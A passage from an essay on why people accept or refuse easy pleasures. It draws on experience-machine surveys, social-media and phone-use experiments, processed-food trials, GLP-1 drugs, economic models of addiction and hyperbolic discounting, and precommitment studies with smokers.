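Weijers and Nicholls object that this tells us very little, because reality comes free in such a comparison. Suppose a person gives probability p to the idea that contact with reality is good in itself, thinks it would be worth V if so, and expects the machine to provide Δ more pleasure than real life, measured on the same scale. They should choose reality when

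pV > Δ

When Δ is zero, even a 1% suspicion that reality matters is enough to make someone choose it. The objection is right that these answers don't show how much people value reality, which we can learn only by asking them to give up something for it. But it doesn't fully account for the answers, because most of Cosker-Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 said they would rather have flipped a coin.

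The surveys suggest that most people value both reality and pleasure, and that many would give up reality for enough pleasure. After the corrections, the share who refuse the machine is between a third and three fifths, depending on who is asked and who else would be left outside it.

### A pill and a permanent high

An experience machine gives people a false picture of the world, which most drugs and electrodes do not. Hindriks and Douven tested a case closer to a drug, a pill that makes people feel much better without changing how they perceive the world. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill.

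The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing the two figures, because the person who takes the pill stays in contact with reality but gives up having feelings that fit their situation. The pill is therefore a poor test of Nozick's argument but a better test of whether people would resist easy satisfiers, so it is discouraging that about half of the participants accepted it. They may have imagined going to work and seeing their friends as usual, only happier. The patient in Tübingen probably imagined the same when he asked for more voltage.

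People respond very differently when pleasure replaces everything else. Inglis (2021) described a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high but no virtual world, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes. A question about everybody's future invites moral judgements that a question about one's own life may not, and some participants may have imagined the high as boring or found the scene disgusting. Still, the contrast with the pill suggests that people object less to artificial pleasure than to losing the rest of their lives to it.

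### First impressions and considered judgements

These are mostly quick answers on a form, and rejecting the machine on reflection takes more than that. Nozick even encourages readers to trust their first reaction. He asks those who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether the thought that only experiences could matter came afterward. But someone who changes their mind after thinking about it has presumably reflected more than someone who keeps their first answer.

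Philosophers have had the most time to think about the machine, and they refuse it about as often as Weijers's students did. This would be good evidence that reflection leads people to reject the machine if the philosophers' answers showed more careful thought. Löhr tested this by giving philosophers and lay people several versions of the machine, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people ignored part of the story or added to it. Philosophers have also read textbooks that treat refusal as the right answer, which may have made them more confident without making them think harder.

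### Whether the refusal is itself a search for happiness

Hedonists can grant that people sincerely prefer reality and still deny that reality is worth anything in itself. Roger Crisp, a hedonist, compared a real life with love and achievement to a machine life that feels exactly the same. The comparison removes most worries about change or malfunction, yet most people still seem to judge the real life better, so a hedonist has to explain why. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people are making a moral judgement, because a real scientist's discoveries help other people and imaginary discoveries don't.

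Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues more generally that pleasure shapes all our desires as we form them, including the desire for reality. On this account, contact with reality is a proxy for happiness. In ordinary life, people who find out whether their friends are loyal tend to do better than people who live in a dream, so they come to want the truth. They go on wanting it even when a machine would make them happier without it. Sharon Hewitt (2009) adds that we cannot see where such intuitions come from, and that thinking harder about them may not reveal it.

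The strong form of Silverstein's argument assumes that people only ever want pleasure. The surveys count against that, because many people turn down the option that would give them more pleasure. He can reply that an unconscious desire for pleasure drives their refusal, but he would need evidence for that desire beyond the answers he is trying to explain. A weaker version of the argument is easier to believe. Some people probably refuse because the thought of plugging in frightens them now, just as some people avoid the dentist even though they would be better off going.

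Even if pleasure did give rise to the desire for reality, that wouldn't make it a desire for pleasure. A child may become attached to a friend because the friend is fun, and years later want that friend to be well even if no news of them will ever arrive. Nozick makes a similar point about a man whose family deceives him. The man enjoys his wife's love because he believes it is real, and he wants it to be real, not just to go on believing that it is.

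The two accounts predict different choices by people who have tried the machine. If the desire for reality depends on how happy it has made people, two blissful years in the machine should weaken that desire. If people value reality for itself, more of them should leave the machine and not return.

### Judgements before and after a trial

Nobody can offer people a real experience machine, and surveys are a poor substitute. Smith objected that people filling in a questionnaire don't feel what they would feel if the machine were in front of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, because people judge what is good for them better when they are calm. That may be true, but the encyclopedia thereby concedes that survey answers are no guide to what people would choose if the offer were real.

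There is reason to expect that people would act differently from how they say they would. Probably few American soldiers would have predicted, before they left for Vietnam, that they would use heroin there, but about a third of them did. Weijers asked people to imagine having tried the machine and enjoyed it, but actually enjoying it would be much more persuasive. A real trial could also put people off, just as many people try a drug once and lose interest.

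*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) looks for evidence of real behaviour in Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. These users have made an actual choice, but they know that the world is virtual, they meet other real people in it, and they can log off. Their use of it is therefore closer to the temporary visits that Nozick allowed than to a lifetime in the experience machine.

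If people changed their minds after trying the machine, we would have to decide which judgement to trust. Before the trial, they judge by the values they have lived by, but they don't know what they are refusing. John Stuart Mill thought that only people who had experienced both of two pleasures could say which was better, and none of the survey participants meets that standard. After the trial, they know what the machine is like, but the experience may have changed the values they judge it by, as stimulation seems to have done in some of de Haan's patients. Status quo bias also affects both judgements, so the later one doesn't automatically correct the earlier one.

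Someone inside Nozick's machine is in an even worse position, because they don't know there is anything to judge. His 1974 version lets them out every two years, when they know both lives and could in principle compare them. But ten minutes outside is very little time to recover from two years of bliss, and they would be comparing life in the machine with a life that had fallen apart while they were away.

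A fairer test would give people who had left the machine several months outside, with work to do and friends to see, before asking again whether they wanted to go back. Someone who still refused would have rejected the machine knowing what it was like, which none of the surveys can show. A choice to return would be harder to interpret. The person might have discovered that they had been wrong about what mattered to them, or the machine might have changed what mattered to them, and they might not be able to tell which.

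## Phones, social media and processed food

Facebook users can leave for a while and then decide whether to go back, which nobody can do with an experience machine. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. These users spent about an hour less a day on Facebook and reported slightly better well-being than people who had kept their accounts. Most of them went back afterward. Several weeks later, the group that had been paid to deactivate was using Facebook's phone app about a fifth less than the comparison group.

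On the whole, people who had recently lived both with and without Facebook chose to use it somewhat less. But going back to it doesn't prove that they approved of it, since people may return out of habit or because their friends are still there.

Most people never try cocaine, but *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that over five billion people use social media, for an average of more than two hours a day. When almost everybody uses something, abstinence is too rare to tell us much, so it is more useful to ask how many users disapprove of their own use and what they do about it.

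### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the main experiment on this question, which ran in the spring and summer of 2020. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. 42% of participants said their phone use over the previous three weeks was about right, and nearly all the others said it was too much.

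Some participants, chosen at random, could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which means that much of this time was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and over the next three weeks 12 minutes less. The effect faded, as it tends to when clinics stop paying patients to stay off drugs, but it did so slowly, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

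The researchers also let a random half of the participants set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and in most versions people who reached a limit couldn't immediately override it. Setting limits was optional and unrewarded, but 89% set one strict enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last weeks of the study.

The limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. If participants had kept strictly to the limits they set, their use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day, but they often gave themselves extra time. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone.

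Still, the limits are good evidence that people act on second-order desires. Someone who sets a limit for tomorrow expects that she will want to use Instagram for longer than she now wants to, and she takes a small step to stop herself.

### How much use goes against people's own wishes

Economists usually define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something now increases the desire to use it later, and a self-control problem means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues used the payments to measure habit formation and the limits to measure self-control problems.

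The payments show how strongly people respond to a price, since $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. If we assume that the limits removed temptation entirely, then temptation increases use by as much as a subsidy of

$2.50 × 24.3 / 56 ≈ $1.10 an hour

Habit makes the long-run effect larger. According to the model, someone who uses the apps for an extra minute a day over three weeks will use them for about 0.34 minutes a day more in the next three weeks because of it, 0.10 minutes more in the three weeks after that, and so on. A permanent extra minute a day therefore adds about 0.49 minutes of habit, and this extra use creates more habit in turn. The total effect of temptation is

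24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the time participants spent on the six apps. If the estimate is right, they would have chosen in advance to spend about a third less time on the apps but were content with the rest.

The figure depends on strong assumptions, such as that use changes linearly with price. The participants had all volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the pandemic had increased most people's phone use. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, and people who find such a feature on their own phones would probably use it less. The true share could well be higher, though, because the limits can't have removed all temptation if people kept extending them. The estimate also rose when the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble American adults.

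Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than an hour for 32%. The experiment predates much of the growth of short videos, which may be harder to put down. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they had designed their platforms. Allcott and colleagues point out in their 2026 summary that when a feature makes people stay longer, the time they spend doesn't show whether they would choose that feature in advance or would rather not have it.

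Knowing about the habit didn't help participants much. Those due to receive the payments correctly predicted that they would still use the apps less after the payments stopped. Cutting down beforehand would have made the paid weeks easier, but in the three weeks before the payments began, their use fell by only about 12% as much as the model predicts for someone who plans ahead.

### Whether "I use it too much" is only talk

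People might complain about their phones because it's the respectable thing to say. Economists call a statement like this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it, and they prefer to study choices that involve money.

Allcott and colleagues gave participants with the limits a series of choices between keeping them for another three weeks and giving them up for money. About 58% turned down at least some money to keep the limits, which is close to the share who had said they used their phones too much. The two groups may not have been exactly the same people, but participants who wanted to cut down, or who scored higher on a questionnaire about phone addiction, also tended to value the limits more.

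Participants had less at stake in these choices than it may seem, because the researchers put the choices into effect for only 0.2% of them. The better evidence is that people set real limits and mostly kept them for weeks. At the start, only 23% had said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, so here their answers understated what they would do.

On average, participants valued three weeks of limits at $4.20, or 20 cents a day. That is enough to show that many of them meant it when they said they wanted to cut down, but not that the desire was strong. People usually go to more trouble over something they badly want to stop.

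### Staying on something you wish did not exist

A time limit helps someone who wants to use an app less while everybody else carries on. Some people would rather everybody stopped using it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured both preferences among more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their fellow students kept using it. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university would also be asked to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to leave, themselves included. Students knew that the researchers might draw a sum at random and make them a real offer based on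 their answers, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment they would need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they would need if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share for whom everyone leaving would be an improvement | 60% | 46% |
| Share who say they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

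It may seem irrational to demand $55 for giving up something that you would pay $24 to get rid of. But the two questions compare being on TikTok with two different alternatives. Suppose we count a campus without TikTok as zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need another $55 to leave by herself, so being the only one who isn't on it is worth

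−$24 − $55 = −$79

She stays because −$24 is better than −$79, and she wishes TikTok didn't exist because zero is better than either. Anyone is in this position if using a product is better for them than not using it while others do, but worse than if it didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

Students' explanations fit this account. Among those who kept using a platform they wanted gone, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason, while fewer mentioned addiction. The researchers also asked about a maps app, which has no social side, and only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without it.

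So a student who disapproves of Instagram but uses it every day may be quite unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She might feel no craving and have excellent self-control. Thinking harder wouldn't make her stop, because she has already concluded, correctly, that in her position she is better off using it. Similarly, Weijers found that more people were willing to enter the experience machine if all their friends and family had already gone in.

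An agreement among parents would help her. Wait Until 8th is an American campaign that asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

The evidence for a trap is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. For Instagram, $6 is a small sum, and just over half of users would not pay for everybody to leave. The participants were college students, who may care more than older people about what their friends are doing. But their answers are hard to dismiss as insincere, because students who said they would prefer a world without a platform were generally willing to pay more to have it switched off, and TikTok users judged the app more harshly when money was involved than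 when it wasn't.

Traps and self-control problems probably make each other worse. Someone who scrolls for longer than she meant to also posts and replies more, so her friends miss more if they log off.

### Gambling and video games

People can become addicted to gambling without such pressure from friends. Psychiatrists classify gambling addiction alongside drug addictions, but it affects only a small minority of gamblers. In 2024 a *Lancet Public Health* commission on gambling estimated that 46% of adults worldwide had gambled in the past year and that 1.4% of adults, or about 3% of those who gamble, had a serious gambling problem.

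Many problem gamblers also recover by themselves. Wendy Slutske reported in 2006 that more than a third of Americans with a history of pathological gambling had no gambling problems in the past year, although only about a tenth had ever sought treatment.

A 2021 review by Matthew Stevens and colleagues estimated that about 3% of people have a video gaming disorder, or 2% in the studies that chose their samples most carefully. *Natural recovery and gaming disorder* (Jin, Adamkovič and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some studies a third to a half of those affected no longer met the criteria when researchers contacted them again. One study followed about 1,800 young Koreans for five years, and nobody who was in the high-risk group at the start stayed in it throughout.

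Jin and colleagues investigated how this happens by interviewing 78 adults in Finland, Slovakia and South Korea, most of whom had sought help for their gaming. Twenty-two had got over their problems without enough treatment aimed at gaming to explain it. The researchers describe six of them in detail and identify a different route to recovery for each. One person's values had changed. For others, the main cause was pressure from other people, a new environment, or recovery from another illness.

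Most of the six still played, but gaming had become less important to them than their work or relationships. They are among the few former addicts in this literature whom researchers have asked about their values over several years. Their stories make it plausible that a change of values can end an addiction, although six people are too few to show how often it does.

### Eating more without enjoying it more

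People can't give up eating completely, as they can games or gambling. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, studied ultra-processed foods, which manufacturers make largely from cheap industrial ingredients and additives, and which now supply most of the calories Americans eat. Twenty adults spent four weeks in a hospital research unit, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. Both diets offered about twice as many calories as the participants needed, with similar amounts of sugar, fat and fibre, and they could eat as much or as little as they liked.

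On the ultra-processed diet, they ate 508 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kg. On the unprocessed diet, they lost 0.9 kg.

Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which counts against the obvious explanation that processed food is a supernormal stimulus, more delicious than anything in nature. They also didn't report feeling hungrier on either diet. But they ate the processed meals much faster, perhaps because soft food is easier to chew and swallow, and the body may take a while to register that it is full. The solid food in the processed meals also had about 85% more calories per gram. Hall and colleagues calculate that up to half of the difference in calorie intake could have come from people eating more to get enough protein, because the processed diet contained slightly less of it.

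Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of eating speed directly in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 people in the Netherlands two almost entirely ultra-processed diets, each for two weeks. One consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly. Participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on that diet, and differences in how much they liked the meals did not explain it. So a manufacturer could make people eat several hundred extra calories a day without making the food any more enjoyable.

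Results from other trials are less consistent. Louie (2026) reviewed four trials, including Hall's, that compared ultra-processed with minimally processed diets in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*. In a Japanese trial with only nine participants, people ate 813.5 more calories a day on the processed diet. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) tested healthier versions of both diets on 55 people, who followed each for eight weeks, in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. Participants lost 1.05% of their body weight on the processed diet and 2.06% on the minimally processed one.

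In the fourth trial, 43 men ate each diet for three weeks, and their calorie intake did not differ significantly between the diets, according to *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) found that 27 young adults ate no more than usual at a buffet after two weeks on a processed diet.

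Louie argues that the diets in these trials differed in too many ways for researchers to blame processing itself. That seems right, but it matters more for food regulation than for whether people can resist these foods. Whatever the cause, some processed foods can make people eat more without their noticing any increase in hunger or enjoyment, and people can't reflect on a pull they don't notice.

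None of these trials shows reflection failing, because the participants weren't trying to resist. Those in Hall's trial had been told to eat as they liked. Dicken's trial comes closer to showing it. Nobody dropped out during the processed diet, but 18% did during the minimally processed one, even though the researchers delivered all the meals free. Those who left may have disliked the food or found it inconvenient, but they gave up the diet on which people lost more weight.

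Dieters are a better test, because they have decided to eat less and must keep to that decision several times a day. Rena Wing and Suzanne Phelan estimated in 2005 that about one in five overweight people intentionally loses at least 10% of their weight and keeps it off for at least a year. By comparison, about four in five Americans who were ever dependent on an illegal drug no longer are.

### Choosing to be less hungry

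Dieters can now take drugs such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, which imitate a gut hormone called GLP-1 and reduce appetite. Someone who takes one to lose weight is acting unusually directly on a second-order desire. She wants to want less food, so she takes a drug that weakens her appetite instead of resisting it at every meal.

Many people make this choice. In a November 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 18% of adults said they had taken a GLP-1 drug, and 12% said they were currently taking one. Some took it for diabetes and may not have been trying to reduce their hunger.

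In a 2025 study of the health records of more than 125,000 overweight Americans who had started on these drugs, Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues found that 65% of those without diabetes stopped within a year, compared with 47% of those with it. The drugs are expensive and often cause nausea, so some may have stopped for those reasons rather than because they preferred their old appetites.

John Wilding and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who had lost about 17% of their weight on semaglutide regained two thirds of what they had lost in the year after they stopped taking it. This suggests that the drug had been responsible for much of the loss. The trial's diet and exercise counselling ended at the same time, which may explain part of the regain. But the obvious change was that they were hungry again, since they presumably still wanted to be thinner, and they knew more about how to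 lose weight than when they started.

The drugs may also weaken the desire for alcohol. In a trial published in 2025 by Christian Hendershot and colleagues, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder took low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. None of the participants had been looking for treatment, so the drug seems to have reduced their craving without their having to decide first that they drank too much. The trial was small and short. If larger trials confirm the result, people who want to drink less could take a weekly injection and have less craving to resist.

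## How people reach a refusal and how they keep to it

A drug like semaglutide may weaken a craving in someone who never decided to resist it. Without that kind of help, a person who reflects and refuses an easy source of satisfaction has to conclude that she doesn't want it, then act on that conclusion when the temptation is in front of her.

The step that matters differs between the human cases. People who turned down the experience machine only had to reach a judgement, because they never had access to a working machine. Dieters have already reached a judgement but mostly fail to carry it out. The patient in Tübingen, as far as we know, had no problem with self-control. He slept on the question and decided he wanted more current. More thought might have changed his mind, but it would do little to help a dieter who already knows what she wants.

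### Judging by the values one has now

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative as he gets older. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to.

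The nobleman predicts how he will change and judges that change by his present values. It isn't obvious that he should, since his older self will be just as sure of being right and may know more about land and peasants. But someone considering heroin has a better reason to trust her present values, because the drug itself may produce her later opinion of it. One of de Haan's patients became sloppy under stimulation and did not mind, but that is weak evidence that he would have agreed to the change beforehand.

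People are also poor at predicting how strong a desire will be. In a 2008 study by Michael Sayette and colleagues, smokers estimated how much money they would want for delaying a cigarette during a future craving. Only those who weren't craving when they made the estimate set it too low. Many people who intend to try something and keep it under control probably make the same mistake.

Frankfurt's account of second-order desires covers which desires a person sides with, but not why. The reasons former addicts give, such as their families and reputations, fit Heyman's view that addicts go wrong by considering only their immediate options. A child's trust, for example, builds up over months, so a person weighs it only when considering many evenings together. In Heyman and Dunn's laboratory task, current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to keep taking the best immediate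 option when this left them worse off in the long run. They may have had this tendency before they ever took drugs.

Identity may work in a similar way. In an English survey that Ildiko Tombor and colleagues published in 2015, recent ex-smokers who already thought of themselves as non-smokers were more likely to still be abstinent months later. But people who find quitting easy probably also find it easy to see themselves as non-smokers.

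### When craving changes the judgement

A person can judge in the morning that they shouldn't smoke and think otherwise by the evening. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton calls this "judgement shift". On his account, tempted people often come to believe, for a while, that one particular cigarette would be fine, so smoking it doesn't go against their judgement at the time. Neil Levy, another philosopher, argued in 2014 that addiction works largely this way. In his view, the dopamine system's response to drug cues leads addicts to conclude, sincerely but briefly, that taking the drug is best.

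If Levy is right, Frankfurt's unwilling addict is hardly ever unwilling while he takes the drug, though he is unwilling in the morning and again the next day.

In 2007 Gary Badger and colleagues asked people in treatment for heroin addiction to put a price on an extra dose of buprenorphine, the opioid they were taking to relieve craving. They asked sometimes just before the patients' regular dose and sometimes just after it. The patients valued the extra dose more highly beforehand, when they were craving, even if they would not receive it for another five days. Their current craving was a poor guide to how they would feel by then, so it seems to have distorted their judgement.

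A tempted person can also keep her general opinion but find an exception to it. Our smoker may still believe that she should quit smoking but decide that tonight doesn't count, because she has had an awful day. Being good at reasoning might make this worse, since finding exception after exception takes some ingenuity.

It can be hard to tell a judgement shift from an honest change of mind. Maslen and colleagues discuss patients with anorexia who alternate between wanting to eat and gain weight and panicking at the thought. If doctors stimulated such a patient's brain, she might endorse her new appetite during stimulation and be horrified by it afterwards. Maslen and colleagues advise against declaring either state her true self, and suggest looking at how stable her preferences are over time, with and without stimulation. By the same test, a smoker who approves of smoking only during a craving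 has probably undergone a judgement shift.

### Judging that the drug is worth it

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a theory around willing addicts in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, how much a person enjoys a drug today depends on today's consumption, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S, which changes from one period to the next according to

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Sₜ + cₜ

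where d is the share of the stock that wears off in each period. For a harmful drug, a larger stock makes the person worse off overall but makes another dose more valuable to her. She knows all this and chooses the plan that gives her the best life by her own lights, with future years counting for somewhat less. She may still become addicted if she cares little about the future or if her present life is bad enough. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that they would be even unhappier without the drug.

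The model predicts that smokers who learn cigarettes will cost more next year will start cutting down now, since smoking today makes them want to smoke more later. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi tested this in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) using American states that had passed a tax increase but not yet introduced it. Smokers did cut down before the tax took effect, so they were looking ahead to some extent. By contrast, the phone users in Allcott's experiment adjusted their use in advance much less than such a model predicts.

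But Becker and Murphy's smoker always carries out her plan, and so has no reason to look for ways of stopping herself from smoking. Many real smokers do look for them. Gruber and Köszegi therefore kept the foresight but gave the present moment extra weight. If u₀ is how well off the person is now and u₁, u₂ and so on are how well off she will be in later periods, she maximises

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

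where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is below 1. With β equal to 1, this is the same as Becker and Murphy's smoker. With a lower β, she plans to quit next month, but next month becomes the present and she puts it off again.

Models of fully rational smokers and of smokers biased toward the present both predict that smokers will respond to future prices, so price data can't show which is right. But the models imply different taxes. If smokers are fully rational, a tax only needs to cover the harm they do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi calculated that if smokers have even a moderate bias toward the present, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher, because it also reduces the harm they do to themselves.

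Becker and Murphy's theory shows that reflection may not protect someone from addiction, because a person could foresee an addiction accurately, weigh it carefully and still choose it. The theory can't show how many addicts choose addiction this way, and the number who try to quit and fail suggests that most don't.

### How preferences reverse as a temptation gets closer

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that a preference for the present is built into how people and animals value delayed rewards. The usual formula is

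V = A/(1 + kD)

where V is the present value of a reward, A is its size, D is the delay before it arrives, and k measures how impatient the person is. This is hyperbolic discounting. Value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and then more and more slowly.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and a smoker can choose between a reward worth 40 units and one worth 100 units that arrives five days later. The smaller reward might be the pleasure of smoking at a party, and the larger one how good she would feel after a week without cigarettes. The table shows what each reward is worth to her as the party approaches. It also shows the values for someone who discounts exponentially, by 10% for each day of delay.

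| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: smaller | Hyperbolic: larger | Exponential: smaller | Exponential: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.64 | 6.25 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 6.67 | 9.09 | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 29.2 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 32.4 | 47.8 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |

Ten days ahead, the hyperbolic smoker prefers the larger reward by 6.25 to 3.64. At the party she prefers the cigarette by 40 to 16.7. If x is the number of days left, she changes her mind when

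40/(1 + x) = 100/(6 + x)

which gives x = 7/3, or about 2.3 days before the party. She has learned nothing new about smoking in the meantime.

A smoker who discounts exponentially never changes her mind. She values a reward at V = Aδᴰ, so the larger reward is worth 100δ⁵/40 times as much as the smaller one, however far away the party is. She waits if δ is above about 0.83 and takes the cigarette if it is below that.

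A discount rate (k) of 1 per day is much higher than researchers usually find for money. In a 1999 study by Kris Kirby and colleagues, k averaged about 0.025 for heroin addicts and 0.013 for people who did not use drugs. At 0.025, someone would take $40 now over $100 later only if the $100 was at least 60 days away. A rate that low can't explain why someone lights a cigarette an hour after swearing off them.

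People seem to discount drugs more steeply than money, but craving probably also contributes to their preference reversals. A cue can make a smoker suddenly want a cigarette, and this would reverse her preference even if she did not discount hyperbolically. Badger's patients put a higher price on a dose when they were craving, even if the dose was still five days away, which discounting alone does not explain. The hyperbolic formula therefore explains well why people act against their plans, but it does not predict well exactly when they will.

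### Removing the option beforehand

Ten days before the party, the smoker in the example would give up to 2.6 units of present value (6.25 − 3.64) to make sure she can't smoke there. She could, for example, arrange to spend the evening with a friend who can't stand smoke. Economists and philosophers call this precommitment. It works only if she acts before her preference reverses, and she will bother only if she expects the reversal.

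Precommitment does not always require reflection. In 1974, Ainslie gave pigeons a key they could peck for a little food at once or leave alone to get more food later. Nearly all of them pecked. He then added an earlier key that, when pecked, prevented the tempting one from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons learned to peck this key regularly, but did not peck it when it had no such effect. Pigeons are presumably wantons in Frankfurt's sense, yet these three protected a larger reward from their own later choice.

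*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial of precommitment with smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao, using a contract much like one that Gruber and Köszegi had suggested. Bank employees approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered a special savings account to 781 of them, chosen at random. Smokers who opened one paid in at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and could add money but not withdraw any for six months. The bank then tested their urine for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and those who failed lost all of it to charity.

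Only 83 of the 781 smokers (11%) signed up, although nearly three quarters had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. About 12% signed up when a bank employee collected deposits from them each week, and about 4% when they had to go to a branch. Those who signed up were more likely than the others to say they already avoided places that made them want to smoke (66% against 51%), which fits the idea that precommitment appeals to people who expect to be tempted.

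The people who signed put in an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Before signing, 74% of them had said they would quit within six months, but 66% failed to.

Even so, the offer seems to have helped. A year after the offer, when no money depended on the result, the bank tested everyone it could find, at short notice. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, of whom 9% to 15% passed, depending on how one counts people who were not tested. Another group received pocket-sized pictures of things like blackened lungs to remind them of the reasons to quit. Nearly everyone accepted a picture, but Giné and colleagues found little evidence that the pictures helped anyone quit.

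The effect looks a little too large. If the contract helped only the people who signed it, a gain of 3.4 percentage points across everyone offered it means that about 32 of every 100 signers quit because of it. But only about 34 of every 100 signers passed the first test, so almost none of those who passed could have been people who would have quit anyway. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer itself may have prompted some people who did not sign to try to quit. Chance may also have inflated the estimate. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, it is also unclear how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the weekly visits. Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts, and Zinman advised it.

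The limits people set on their phones were far more popular, probably because they were free and easy to loosen. There seems to be a trade-off, since few people will accept a commitment strong enough to hold against a serious craving.

### Rules that make one choice stand for many

Someone who can't remove a temptation can make a rule about it. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie argues that a personal rule works by making each choice a precedent for later ones. If a smoker believes that smoking tonight means she will also smoke tomorrow and the day after, she has much more to lose than one evening's abstinence.

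The arithmetic supports this. Suppose she faces the earlier choice every day, between 40 units at once and 100 units five days later, with k still at 1. If she believes that today's choice will settle n days, including today, she compares

40(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

with

100(1/6 + 1/7 + … + 1/(n + 5))

When the choice covers a single day, smoking is worth 40 and abstaining 16.7. Over a week, smoking is still worth more, at 104 to 82. At sixteen days, abstaining becomes worth more, at 136.2 to 135.2, and the gap keeps growing as days are added. An exponential discounter gains nothing from a rule that covers many days, because she would make the same choice each day anyway.

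Experiments partly support this. Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found in 2001 that students were more willing to wait for larger amounts of money or pizza when they chose for a whole series of occasions at once. In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso found something similar in rats, which presumably don't make rules. People can also treat separate choices as a series when nothing forces them to, by deciding that tonight's cigarette is the same choice as tomorrow's.

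But a rule's strength depends on the belief that breaking it sets a precedent. The smoker may persuade herself that her birthday is different, and she may be right. If she breaks the rule for a poor reason, she has evidence that it doesn't bind her, which is why one lapse can end a long period of abstinence. Rules can also help people keep to a bad judgement as effectively as a good one. Maslen and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that some patients with anorexia may need more and more control to hold back their desire for food.

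Holton thinks willpower depends less on such calculations than on not reopening the question. The best-known experiments on waiting, by the psychologist Walter Mischel, fit his view quite well. Young children could eat one treat immediately or wait about a quarter of an hour for two. *The skill of self-control* describes how the children who succeeded covered their eyes, sang to themselves or tried to fall asleep. Children told to think "fun thoughts" waited twice as long as those told to think about the reward, although on Ainslie's account thinking about what they stood to gain should have helped.

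If this is true of adults, the timing of reflection matters a lot. Thinking carefully about cigarettes would help the smoker ten days before the party, but at the party it would help her more to talk to someone.

### People with good self-control seldom use it

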